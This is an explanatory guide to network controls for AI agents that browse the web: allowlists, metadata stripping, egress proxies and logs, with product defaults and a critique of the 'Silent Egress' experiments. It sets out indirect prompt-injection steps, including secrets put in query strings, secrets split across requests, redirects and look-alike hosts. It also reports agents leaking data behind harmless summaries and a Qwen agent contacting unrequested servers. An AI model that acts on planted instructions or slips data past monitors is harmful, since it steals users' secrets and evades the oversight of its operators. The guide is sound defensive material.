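# Domain Allowlists, Metadata Stripping and Egress Logging for AI Agents with Web Access

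## How can a web page make an agent send out private data?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web fetcher or a code runner. The model itself produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The software then adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next step. Many agents can also read their user's email, files or company records, because an assistant without that access is of limited use.

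Anyone who controls a web page can plant instructions in it, and an agent that reads the page may follow them as though the user had typed them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can lead to exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of private data to an outside party.

Engineers can use three controls against such leaks. A domain allowlist names the only hosts an agent may contact, and software blocks requests to all others. Before a page enters the agent's context, metadata stripping removes the parts that a human visitor would not see. An egress log records each request that leaves the agent's environment for another machine.

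### Addresses and pages

A web address such as `https://library.example/search?title=emma` has four main parts. The scheme (`https`) is the method of connection, the host (`library.example`) is the machine to contact, the path (`/search`) picks out a page on that machine, and the query (`title=emma`) gives the machine some details to work with. Only the host determines where the request goes, but the machine also receives the path and the query, which can hold almost any text. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so loading a page lets the host's owner read whatever text the sender put in the address.

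Web pages also have several parts that visitors don't see, most of them meant for search engines, chat programs and screen readers. The words a browser displays are called the page's rendered text.

| Part of a page | What it is for | Where a visitor might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the page | In the browser tab |
| Meta description | Sums up the page in a sentence or two | In search results |
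| Open Graph tags | Supply a title, description and image for link previews | In the preview card under a shared link |
| Comments | Hold developers' notes in the page's code | Nowhere |
| Alt text | Describes an image for people who cannot see it | Only if the image fails to load |
| Structured data | Gives facts such as author, date or price in a form that software can parse, often in the Schema.org vocabulary | Nowhere directly |
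| Response headers | Travel ahead of the page with technical details, such as its format or a redirect | Nowhere |

Publishers fill in these fields for ordinary reasons, and often repeat the same text in several of them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) is a news story about live sites that hide text aimed at agents. Its own web page includes the story's one-sentence description three times, in a meta description, an Open Graph tag and a similar tag for Twitter.

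The software that fetches a page determines which parts reach a model. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions planted in it, then asked an AI system about the bins. The system's text extractor, a program that keeps a page's words and drops its code, discarded the two instructions in a comment and in alt text. The other four came through as ordinary text, including one in white on a white background.

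### One leak from start to finish

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to summarise an article about invoicing. Earlier in the session the agent opened a settings file, so the context already contains the access key to the firm's payment account. The author of the article is a thief. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, a study from eBay, break a leak of this kind into five steps, which in the bookkeeper's case run as follows:

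1. An address enters the session, because the bookkeeper pastes a link.
2. Software fetches the page and adds its title, description and text to the context, next to the bookkeeper's request and the access key.
3. The model follows an instruction that the thief planted in the description, where it passes for a routine technical requirement.
4. The model writes a tool call for a web request to a host that the thief owns, with the access key in the query.
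5. The software carries out the call, and the key arrives in the thief's server log.

The model then writes a good summary of the article, which is all the bookkeeper sees. The fetcher and the request tool both did what the firm installed them to do. Lan and colleagues found that 95% of the successful leaks in their tests ended with a harmless-looking answer, so anyone who checks only the agent's replies will probably miss the theft.

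### Why the model follows the page

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that the model retrieves. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. Greshake's team tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, using a browser sidebar that let the model read whatever page was open. They also built mock applications that could search, fetch URLs and send email.

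Bing Chat followed instructions in HTML comments, which Saxton's extractor would have removed. The chat window blocked certain requests when a user typed them but not when they came from a web page, and in most cases the model kept following the planted instruction for the rest of the conversation. In one demonstration, the assistant persuaded a user to give a name and then offered a link containing information derived from it. The paper shows that the weakness is real but doesn't report how often attacks succeed.

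A web page can make an agent send out private data because software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched page into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model predicts the next token from all of them, so a stranger's text ends up on the same level as the user's. Lan and colleagues call this context flattening.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone enters a database command where a website expects a name or a date, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's data so that the database never treats the data as a command. They can't enforce that separation inside a language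 model, where, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers try to separate a fetched page from instructions by wrapping it in special markers or adding a warning that what follows is only data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Google's guidance for browser agent developers (Chrome for Developers, 2026) likewise says that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell offer one explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. Across 1,000 attempts on agents, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as this confusion grew. They probed four mid-sized models and left larger ones to future work.

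Training has made the newest models much harder to fool. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also reports a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark for these attacks.

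An agent that runs on one of these models is a much less attractive target than Bing Chat was in 2023. But an attack that works 2% of the time can still succeed, because a thief can put the same page in front of thousands of agents, some of which run on older or cheaper models. Attacks can also be hidden in far more places than any test set covers, since Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a potential carrier. OpenAI concludes that designers should limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

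### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this sort of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart.

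An agent is in much the same position. It has its user's authority to open files and make web requests, but the text that directs it may come from someone with no authority. Lan and colleagues point out that the confusion in the classic case is over which party the program is serving, while with an agent it is over what the user meant, because the request to summarise a page and the page's own instructions reach the model together.

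Hardy's fix was the capability, a credential that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would have received one capability from the user for the debugging output and another from the system for the statistics, so it could not have used the system's permission to write to the file the user named. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that no equivalent fix exists. On this view, a designer should consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and restrict those tools until the possible harm is tolerable.

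### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. All three are necessary, because without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the agent never reads the planted instruction, and without outside communication the agent may follow the instruction but can't leak anything. OpenAI uses a shorter scheme, in which an attacker needs a source (some way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

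Web access can meet two of Willison's conditions at once. An agent has to send a request to fetch a page, so the tool that brings in untrusted text can also send data out. Greshake and colleagues had already warned that operations that look like reading, such as a search or a page fetch, can carry information to an attacker. Willison adds two other routes, images that load from an outside host and links that a user clicks.

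All three conditions were present in Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in 2025. Willison recounts that a security firm showed that a web page disguised as an integration guide, with instructions in one-pixel type, could lead the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by visiting a malicious site.

Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This is some evidence that closing the route is a practical repair, but a vendor can do so only in its own product. Users who combine tools from several suppliers can recreate all three conditions, even if nobody designed the combination.

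### Pages that nobody asked for

The bookkeeper chose the article, but a good deal of software fetches pages without being asked. Chat programs such as Slack and Discord fetch any address that someone pastes into a conversation so that they can show a title and a preview image. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) calls this unfurling. Some agents do something similar when a user merely mentions a link.

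Lan and colleagues call an attack through this channel implicit prompt injection, and reserve "indirect" for content that the user explicitly retrieves. Greshake and colleagues originally used "indirect" more broadly, to include emails that simply arrive in an inbox. The distinction is still useful in practice, because only users who ask for a page have a chance to be wary of an unfamiliar site. The planted text may also be in a description or an Open Graph tag, which the preview software reads and the user never looks at.

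Link previews can also leak data. An agent's reply in a chat may include a link with private data in its address. At one time, the data leaked only if the user clicked the link. PromptArmor, the firm behind the Antigravity demonstration, warns that a link preview makes the same type of network request as a click. The chat program can therefore send the data out as soon as the reply appears, without using the agent's own web fetcher.

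### Where each control acts

Metadata stripping happens after the software fetches a page and before the page enters the model's context. In the bookkeeper's case, it would delete the article's description, which contained the thief's instruction. If the thief had put the instruction in the article's visible text, stripping would not have removed it.

The domain allowlist acts later, between the tool call and the outside network. By then the model may already have followed the instruction and put the access key into a web address. All the agent's outbound traffic must pass through an egress proxy, a program outside the agent's control. The proxy checks the host in the address against the allowlist and refuses the request because the attacker's host isn't listed. Chrome for Developers recommends this kind of restriction, with access limited to sites relevant to the user's task.

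The egress log records requests as they leave through the same exit, and keeps the record where the agent cannot change it. The log does not stop the key from leaving, but it gives the firm a way to find out, which the summary on the bookkeeper's screen never would. Refused requests are worth recording too because, as David C observes, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and the failed calls may expose it early.

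## How does a domain allowlist work, and where should it be enforced?

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm gives its agent an allowlist with two entries, `payments.example` and `*.ledger.example`, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain. The list stops the thief only if the software correctly identifies the host in each address and every request goes through the check.

### The check, step by step

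Given an address and a list, a careful check runs as follows:

1. Parse the address with a standard URL parser and take the host from the result. Refuse any scheme other than `https`, or `http` where a listed service needs it.
2. Normalise the host name. Put it in lower case, drop a final dot, and convert accented or non-Latin letters to the ASCII form that the domain name system (DNS) uses.
3. Compare the host with each entry, one whole label at a time. Labels are the pieces between the dots. Refuse the request if no entry matches.
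4. Look up the host's IP addresses, the numbers that machines use to find each other. Refuse the request if any of them is internal, and otherwise connect to one of the addresses just checked.
5. Refuse any request method that the task doesn't need.
6. Send the request. If the response is a redirect to another address, go back to step 1 with the new address.

An error at any step, such as a lookup timeout, also results in a refusal. The comparison comes before the lookup because a lookup sends the name to outside servers, which can leak data.

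In step 3, an exact entry matches a host only if both have the same labels in the same order. For a wildcard entry with *m* labels after the asterisk and a host with *n* labels, the check requires that *n* is greater than *m* and that the host's last *m* labels are identical to the entry's. With the firm's two entries, six sample addresses come out like this:

| Address | What the check finds | Verdict |
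|---|---|---|
| `https://API.Ledger.example/v2/rates` | In lower case, the host ends in `ledger.example` and has one more label in front | Allow |
| `https://ledger.example/` | The host has no label in front, and the wildcard covers only subdomains | Refuse |
| `https://payments.example.refunds.example/` | The host begins with a listed name but belongs to the owner of `refunds.example` | Refuse |
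| `https://mypayments.example/` | The host ends with the same characters as a listed name, but `mypayments` is a different label | Refuse |
| `https://files.ledger.example/` | The name matches, but the lookup returns an internal address | Refuse |
| `https://payments.example/receipt`, which redirects to `https://collector.example/` | The first address passes, and the redirect leads to an unlisted host | Allow the first request, refuse the second |

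The two look-alike hosts in the table can pass checks that match the listed name too loosely. The owner of `refunds.example` can put any labels in front of it, including somebody else's domain name. The resulting host will pass a check that searches for the listed name at the start of the host or anywhere in the address. `mypayments.example`, which anyone could register, will pass a check that compares only the final characters.

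Even when the comparison is correct, the same entry can match different hosts in different products. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an exact host matches only itself, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The pattern `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not the bare domain, `**.example.com` covers both, and deny rules always override allow rules. In the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent, a plain domain also covers all its subdomains, so in GitHub's example `packages.contoso.corp` allows `prod.packages.contoso.corp` too. An administrator who copies a list of exact hosts from Codex to Copilot therefore allows their subdomains as well.

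### Internal addresses, methods and redirects

The lookup in step 4 protects machines that outsiders normally can't reach. An agent on a company network may be able to connect to internal databases, or to services on its own machine that don't require a password. On many cloud servers, the address 169.254.169.254 leads to a metadata service that can give temporary credentials to programs on the server. A domain's owner chooses which IP address its name points to, so a public-looking name can lead to any of these. The danger is greatest with broad wildcards, which admit hosts that no reviewer has checked.

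Products differ in which internal addresses they block. Codex blocks all private destinations unless the user makes an exception. The proxy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuses a listed name if it resolves only to the user's own machine or to link-local addresses, which include the metadata service's address. But it connects to listed names that resolve to addresses on a company's private network, such as those beginning with 10. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address a listed name resolved to. Docker's sandbox for agents blocks private and loopback ranges by default.

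A domain's owner can also change the IP address it resolves to between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. The agent's network proxy can prevent this by connecting to the IP address it checked instead of looking up the domain again. Codex makes what OpenAI calls a best-effort check, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Where hostile DNS is a concern, OpenAI recommends adding a control at a lower layer of the network.

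Each web request has a method that specifies an action, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to send data for processing. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, in a copy from May 2026, describes a setting for Codex's cloud version that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The setting prevents ordinary uploads and most changes to outside systems. It wouldn't have protected the bookkeeper's key, which was in the query part of the address, because a GET request sends the full address.

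Redirects can bypass an allowlist because many programs follow them automatically. A web fetcher may check the address it receives from the model, then pass it to a standard library that follows a redirect to a second host without another check. Developers can fix this by turning off automatic redirects and running the whole check on each new address. An egress proxy checks the second host anyway, because the fetcher has to request a new connection from it whenever the host changes.

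### Three places to put the check

A firm can apply the list in the tool-call handler (the software that carries out the model's tool calls), in an egress proxy, or in a firewall that filters traffic by IP address. These three places differ in how much of a request they can read and how much traffic reaches them.

| Place | What it can read | What it misses when the agent can run code |
|---|---|---|
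| Tool-call handler | The full address, method and content | Connections that a script or command opens for itself |
| Egress proxy | For HTTPS, normally the host name and port | Programs that ignore the proxy settings, if another way out exists, and connections under a false name |
| Firewall by IP address | The IP address and port | Which of several services at a permitted address the program contacts |

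The tool-call handler has the most information because it runs before the request is encrypted. It can enforce rules about URL paths and HTTP methods, and it may be enough for an agent whose only tool is a web fetcher. But once an agent can run code, the handler receives only the request to run a script, not the connections the script makes. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, illustrates this with an invoice agent on Microsoft's Foundry service. The agent needs two APIs (interfaces through which programs use a service), but a new helper library might follow some other URL, and a rule inside one piece of web-request code covers only the calls that use that code.

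An egress proxy can also cover scripts, if they have no other way to reach the network. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes how Codex starts a proxy on the user's machine and puts its address in the settings of every program it launches. A program can ignore these settings, so the operating system has to block connections that bypass the proxy.

Claude Code blocks connections that bypass its proxy. On Linux, it runs each command in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that leads only to the proxy. On a Mac, it uses the system's Seatbelt framework to block other connections. Tools that ignore the proxy settings, such as most database drivers, then fail even when their host is on the allowlist. Traffic that isn't TCP, including `ping` and the newest version of HTTP, can't leave at all. This is inconvenient for developers, but it prevents programs from avoiding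 the allowlist check by ignoring the proxy.

### What encryption hides from a proxy

HTTPS encrypts the path, query, method and content of a request on its way to the host. The client sends the proxy the hostname and usually repeats it in the connection's unencrypted opening message, called the TLS hello. An ordinary proxy can therefore check whether `payments.example` is on the list, but it can't read the access key in the query or restrict requests to GET.

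To check more than the domain, a firm can have its proxy decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again, a practice called TLS termination. Programs in the agent's environment will accept this only if someone installs the proxy's certificate there. The built-in Claude Code proxy doesn't decrypt requests by default. An experimental option allows it to decrypt them and insert real credentials, so that the agent's commands never contain those credentials, but the option doesn't filter content. For content checks, Anthropic tells users to supply their own proxy.

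Without decryption, the proxy also has to rely on a name the client supplies. Code in the sandbox may be able to give an allowlisted name and reach a different host, which Anthropic lists among the sandbox's limitations. A gateway can compare the claimed name with the IP address the program is contacting, but this check can also be wrong.

Guidi (2026), in *Moon MCHN*, describes two such flaws in a tool that runs programs in virtual machines. The gateway looked up every claimed name first, so one machine could use up the shared lookup capacity with names that were slow to resolve, and the gateway then denied other machines' legitimate connections. In some configurations, a machine could also reach a site on the deny list, because the gateway checked that list only after discarding names it couldn't confirm.

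Version 0.3.1, released in December 2026, changes the order of the checks. The gateway first refuses forbidden IP addresses, then refuses any claimed name on the deny list without looking it up. It makes a lookup only when the name alone would permit the connection, because an unconfirmed name is enough to refuse a connection but not to allow one. Some capacity problems remain, since a machine whose list allows nearly everything can still trigger lookups of any name.

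### Why IP rules fail on shared networks

A firewall covers every program and protocol, but it filters by IP address, and many services don't have IP addresses of their own. They sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers answer requests for many customers' sites. Thousands of unrelated sites may share one IP address, and a site's addresses may change from one day to the next.

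In *Pitfall*, an engineering team describes trying to restrict its agents to Anthropic's API in April 2026. The team wrote a firewall rule that allowed traffic only to the IP range Anthropic publishes. The range was genuine, but the API sits behind Cloudflare, a CDN, so the agents' requests went to Cloudflare addresses and the rule blocked every call to the API. The team withdrew the rule the same day.

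Listing Cloudflare's addresses would have been worse. They change, and millions of customers share them, so the rule would have let the agents contact any of those customers' sites as well. The account recommends making a proxy inside the team's own network the only destination open to the agents. The firewall then has to allow only one stable address, and the proxy handles Anthropic's changing addresses.

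A similar limit affects firms that let Anthropic's agents into their own systems. A firm can admit traffic from Anthropic's published IP range, but Anthropic says its services share that range, so the rule admits traffic from all of Anthropic's infrastructure. A separate list of allowed websites, attached to each credential, determines which of the firm's systems the agent may call.

If an agent can run code, the firewall or isolated network should allow connections only to the proxy, and the proxy should check domain names. The tool-call handler can also check paths and methods. The proxy deserves the closest review of these parts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the established isolation software had been dependable, while the company's custom allowlist proxy was the part that failed, in a leak through an approved host.

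### What current products do by default

The main coding agents all have network controls, but in several of them the controls are off by default. The settings below come from documentation dated between May and December 2026.

| Product | Default setting | Hosts that commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Sandbox off | No sandbox limit |
| Claude Code in the cloud | "Limited" access | Package registries and other listed domains |
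| Codex on the user's machine | Network off | None |
| Codex in the cloud | Internet on during setup, then off | None once the agent starts work |
| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list |
| Copilot app on the user's machine | Sandbox off | No sandbox limit |

When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, its domain allowlist is empty. The first time a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally prompts the user to approve it, though a strict setting blocks the host outright. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It doesn't cover the agent's own web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules, or local MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools). To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

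Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists "Limited" as the default for sessions on Anthropic's own servers. Claude Tag, a beta service that lets people give Claude work in Slack, sends requests from its sandbox to a firm's systems through Anthropic's Agent Proxy. The proxy carries only HTTP and HTTPS, so a firm whose database uses another protocol has to put a web interface in front of it.

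Codex turns off the agent's network access by default, both on the user's machine and in the cloud. On the user's machine, a developer who turns it on gets unrestricted access, because the proxy that applies domain rules is a separate feature, also off by default. Turning on only the proxy has no effect, since the network stays off. In the cloud, setup scripts have full internet access to install software. Codex removes the secrets configured for setup before the agent starts, which limits what a planted instruction could steal.

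Developers who turn on internet access in the cloud version can start with an empty allowlist, all domains, or a preset called "Common dependencies". The preset has about 70 domains, including very broad ones such as `google.com`, `github.com` and `azure.com`. It blocks requests to a domain an attacker has just registered, but it includes services where attackers can open accounts, so data can still leave through an approved host.

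Copilot's cloud agent has its firewall and GitHub's recommended allowlist turned on by default. The list includes software registries, container registries and the authorities that issue web certificates. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it.

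Products also differ in what happens when the sandbox can't start. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless an administrator has configured it to exit instead. In the Copilot app, the command fails with an error (GitHub, 2026).

### Building a list from real traffic

Few developers can name every host that an agent needs, because a single software installation may contact several. They can identify these hosts by running the agent on ordinary tasks in a test environment and recording its connections. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* logs network activity so that developers can check which domains a workflow needs before they deploy it.

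In Imam's invoice agent example, the developer writes a policy that allows a finance host and a vendor host and denies everything else. The developer first runs the policy in "Audit" mode to observe the agent's calls, and later in "Enforced" mode, which blocks unapproved destinations. Imam recommends starting with exact host names, because a reviewer doesn't have to work out what a wildcard includes. The Foundry feature was still in preview in September 2026, and Microsoft did not intend it for production use.

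The list also needs hosts unrelated to the user's task. Docker warns that a policy limited to package registries would cut a coding agent off from its own model, which usually runs on the supplier's servers. Some products allow such hosts automatically. Foundry permits the connections its platform requires, and Copilot's firewall always allows the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub, so the list a user sees may leave out some hosts the agent can reach.

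Someone has to review the recorded hosts before approving them, because the log can include destinations the agent had no reason to contact. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* collects reports from 2026 of agents contacting addresses nobody had given them. In one session, an agent running on Qwen3.8, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, made 16 requests to invented Alibaba Cloud addresses instead of the documentation page it had named. Another project's bug report, which doesn't name the model, describes 11 similar requests, including one that carried a fragment of a file the agent was working on.

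The AI company Cohere recorded a Qwen agent trying to upload a test string to an Alibaba server during an evaluation. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere put the rate at less than one call in 100,000 and couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. An allowlist that omits the server blocks these uploads whatever their cause, but a developer who built the list by copying every host from the log would have allowed them.

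### Who may change the list

The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own limits, so Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from writing to its main settings files. If a user turns off file protection and keeps only the network limits, a command could change those files to allow more access on the next run. Anthropic recommends that combination only when the user trusts the commands not to do this.

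A downloaded project can also contain settings, perhaps written by a stranger. Only the user or an administrator can turn on Claude Code's strict allowlist, and a project's files cannot affect that setting. Administrators can go further and accept only the domains in their central settings. Otherwise, Claude Code combines the lists from different settings files, so a developer can add hosts to the firm's list.

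In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can request extra hosts for a single command, and a second model reviews the request. Approval lasts only while that command runs. Deny rules still apply, and either the strict allowlist or the administrators' lock disables these requests. The user doesn't have to answer a prompt for every host, but a model then makes part of the decision.

GitHub gives organisations similar powers over Copilot. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), administrators can set the firewall and its allowlist for all of an organisation's repositories or, as is the default, let each repository decide. Repository administrators can add their own hosts unless the organisation forbids it, but they can't remove the organisation's entries. In October 2026, GitHub extended central control to Copilot on developers' own machines, with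 policies that developers can't weaken (GitHub, 2026).

### Testing that the list really blocks

Only a test can show whether the network enforces the rules in the settings file. Imam recommends making one call that should succeed and one that should fail. The first call is needed because a broken connection would also pass a test that checked only for blocking, as the failed rule for Anthropic's API would have.

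The test has to run in the same environment as the agent's commands. In Claude Code, a command the user types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test. Codex has a `codex sandbox` command that runs any program under Codex's restrictions. The command was still part of the product in November 2026, when *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described how Codex enforces its limits on each operating system.

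A thorough test also tries the routes that a simple check could miss:

- a program that ignores the proxy settings
- a direct connection to an unlisted IP address
- a listed page that redirects to an unlisted host
- a listed name that resolves to an internal address

Testers can run all of these against servers they own, with made-up data, and repeat them after each software update.

Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, tested several Linux arrangements with a stand-in agent on Ubuntu machines. One used systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, which has a setting that denies IP addresses and another that gives a program a private network with no outside connection. Bartlett applied both settings from an ordinary user's account, and the agent still reached the internet under each. Neither setting produced an error, and only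 one left a line in the system journal.

Poettering (2022), in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes*, explained part of the problem on a mailing list for systemd developers. The IP rules depend on small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, which accepts them only from privileged processes. A copy of systemd running with an ordinary user's rights generally can't install them, but the setting remains in the file, where a reader would assume it works.

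Bartlett also wrote a firewall rule that accepted traffic from every user except the agent. It blocked the agent and passed every test. But the kernel sends the last packets when a connection closes, and those packets belong to no user, so the rule refused them for everybody on the machine. The rule stayed in place for about six hours before Bartlett noticed the refusals in the kernel log.

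## Do network controls work better than instructions to the model?

A leak needs two events. The model has to write a request that carries the secret, and the surrounding software has to let that request out:

P(leak) = P(attempt) × P(the request gets out, given an attempt)

Instructions to the model, such as a warning that web pages are only data, can reduce how often it obeys an attacker's instructions. A correctly enforced allowlist blocks requests to every unlisted host, even when the model does obey. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly states that defences in the prompt or the model need little or no change to the agent, but cannot control what it does once an attack has succeeded.

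Experiments so far suggest that network controls work better than instructions to the model when the attacker's server is not on the allowlist. However, the most direct comparison has several flaws, and it tested a small model that attempts far more leaks than the newest models do.

### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues, whose five steps described the bookkeeper's leak, built a test agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page while its context held a made-up secret. A second server acted as the attacker's server and recorded every request it received, so the researchers could count leaks without relying on the agent's replies.

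They varied three things:

- where the planted instruction was: the title, the meta description, the body or the text of a link
- how the agent reached the page: directly or through up to three redirects
- how the secret left: whole, in one request, or in four pieces

The experiment tested 16 combinations of conditions (4 × 2 × 2) 30 times each, for 480 runs in total. The attacker's server received at least one request in 423 runs (88.1%), and the agent's reply rarely indicated this. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server, so the planted instructions must have caused the leaks.

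When the instruction asked for the whole secret at once, 238 of 240 runs leaked. In the two runs that did not leak, the instruction was in the meta description. Redirects made almost no difference.

The setup helped the attacker because the secret was already in the context and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) explained only how to call tools. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also call their success rates a lower bound because the planted instructions were so plain. The 88% is best read as a result for one small model in one permissive setup, and the rate for real agents could be higher or lower.

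### Splitting the secret

Lan and colleagues call the four-piece version sharded exfiltration. The model splits the secret across several requests, and the attacker joins the pieces after receiving them. A filter that searches each request for a complete access key finds nothing, because no single request contains one.

The technique is less reliable, since the model has to follow a longer instruction and keep track of the pieces over several tool calls. Combining the direct and redirected runs gives these totals:

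| Place of the instruction | Leaks, whole secret | Leaks, four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Meta description | 58 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Title | 60 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Link text | 60 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| All | 238 of 240 (99%) | 185 of 240 (77%) |

The last column probably overstates the thief's success, because a run counts as a leak if even one request arrives. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but give no figure for it. In their worked example, a 20-character key is split into four pieces of four characters, so the thief would be missing four characters even if every piece arrived.

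Their measure of stealth is also unreliable. They define Leak@*k* as the share of runs in which at least one of the first *k* requests contains sensitive data. They claim that splitting the secret (sharding) cuts single-request leakage by 73%, based on a drop in Leak@1 from 0.967 to 0.263. But they report a Leak@3 of 0.158 for the same runs. Leak@3 can never be smaller than Leak@1, because any run that leaks in its first request also leaks within its first three. At least one figure is wrong, or the calculation didn't follow the definition.

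The definition also counts any fragment of the secret as a leak, so the first request of a sharded leak should nearly always count, and Leak@1 should be close to 0.77. The reported 0.263 would make more sense if the software had searched for something longer than a fragment.

Splitting a key into pieces could plausibly still get it past a filter, because a search for the whole key will miss a quarter of it. But Lan and colleagues didn't test split keys against any of their filters, so the paper doesn't measure how well splitting evades them. An allowlist blocks requests to unlisted hosts whether they carry the whole key or a piece of it.

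### Instructions against filters

To compare defences, Lan and colleagues used only one combination: an instruction in the page's body, a direct link and the whole secret in one request. They ran it 30 times under each of nine settings.

Two of the defences were text for the model to read. The hardened system prompt told it never to follow instructions from web content, and the delimiters were tags around the page with a note that everything inside was untrusted data. The other defences were code that checked each request before it left. One was an allowlist of four domains that required an exact match.

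| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| Hardened system prompt | 20 of 30 | 0.667 |
| Delimiters | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| System prompt and delimiters | 17 of 30 | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 of 30 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 of 30 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| All of these | 0 of 30 | 0 |

With the allowlist, the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, just as it did with no defence, and the software blocked the attempt every time. With the hardened system prompt, the model still leaked the secret in two runs out of three.

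Delimiters alone had no effect, as Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion would suggest. Adding delimiters to the system prompt reduced leaks from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the zeros are worth

Lan and colleagues deliberately chose a host that no reasonable allowlist would include, so the result was certain to be zero if the code worked. The runs confirm that the check works and that the model would otherwise have leaked the secret. They don't measure how often a real thief could steal data through a listed host, a problem the researchers acknowledge.

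Thirty runs is also a small sample. If the true leak rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no leaks in 30 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05
*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A defence that fails nearly one time in ten would therefore still show no failures in one such experiment out of twenty. The small sample matters less for an allowlist, because the same code produces the same result for the same host every time. An allowlist is more likely to fail on kinds of address that nobody tested, and repeating the test on one address wouldn't reveal those failures. The small sample is a real limitation for the keyword and entropy filters, because their results depend on what the model happens to write.

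Those filters' results have other problems. "Redirect detection" blocked bare IP addresses, certain domain endings and any path containing words such as "collect". The paper's sample attack address has "collect" in its path. If the tests used a similar address, the filter may have succeeded only because the researchers had included a word it blocked. The runs also used direct links, so they didn't test the filter against redirects.

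Attempts fell from 30 to 25 under redirect detection, to 7 under the keyword filter and to none under the entropy filter, which looks for random-looking strings. This is surprising because a filter acts after the model has written its tool call, so it shouldn't change how often the model makes a first attempt. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when monitoring is active, but they describe no way for it to detect the monitoring.

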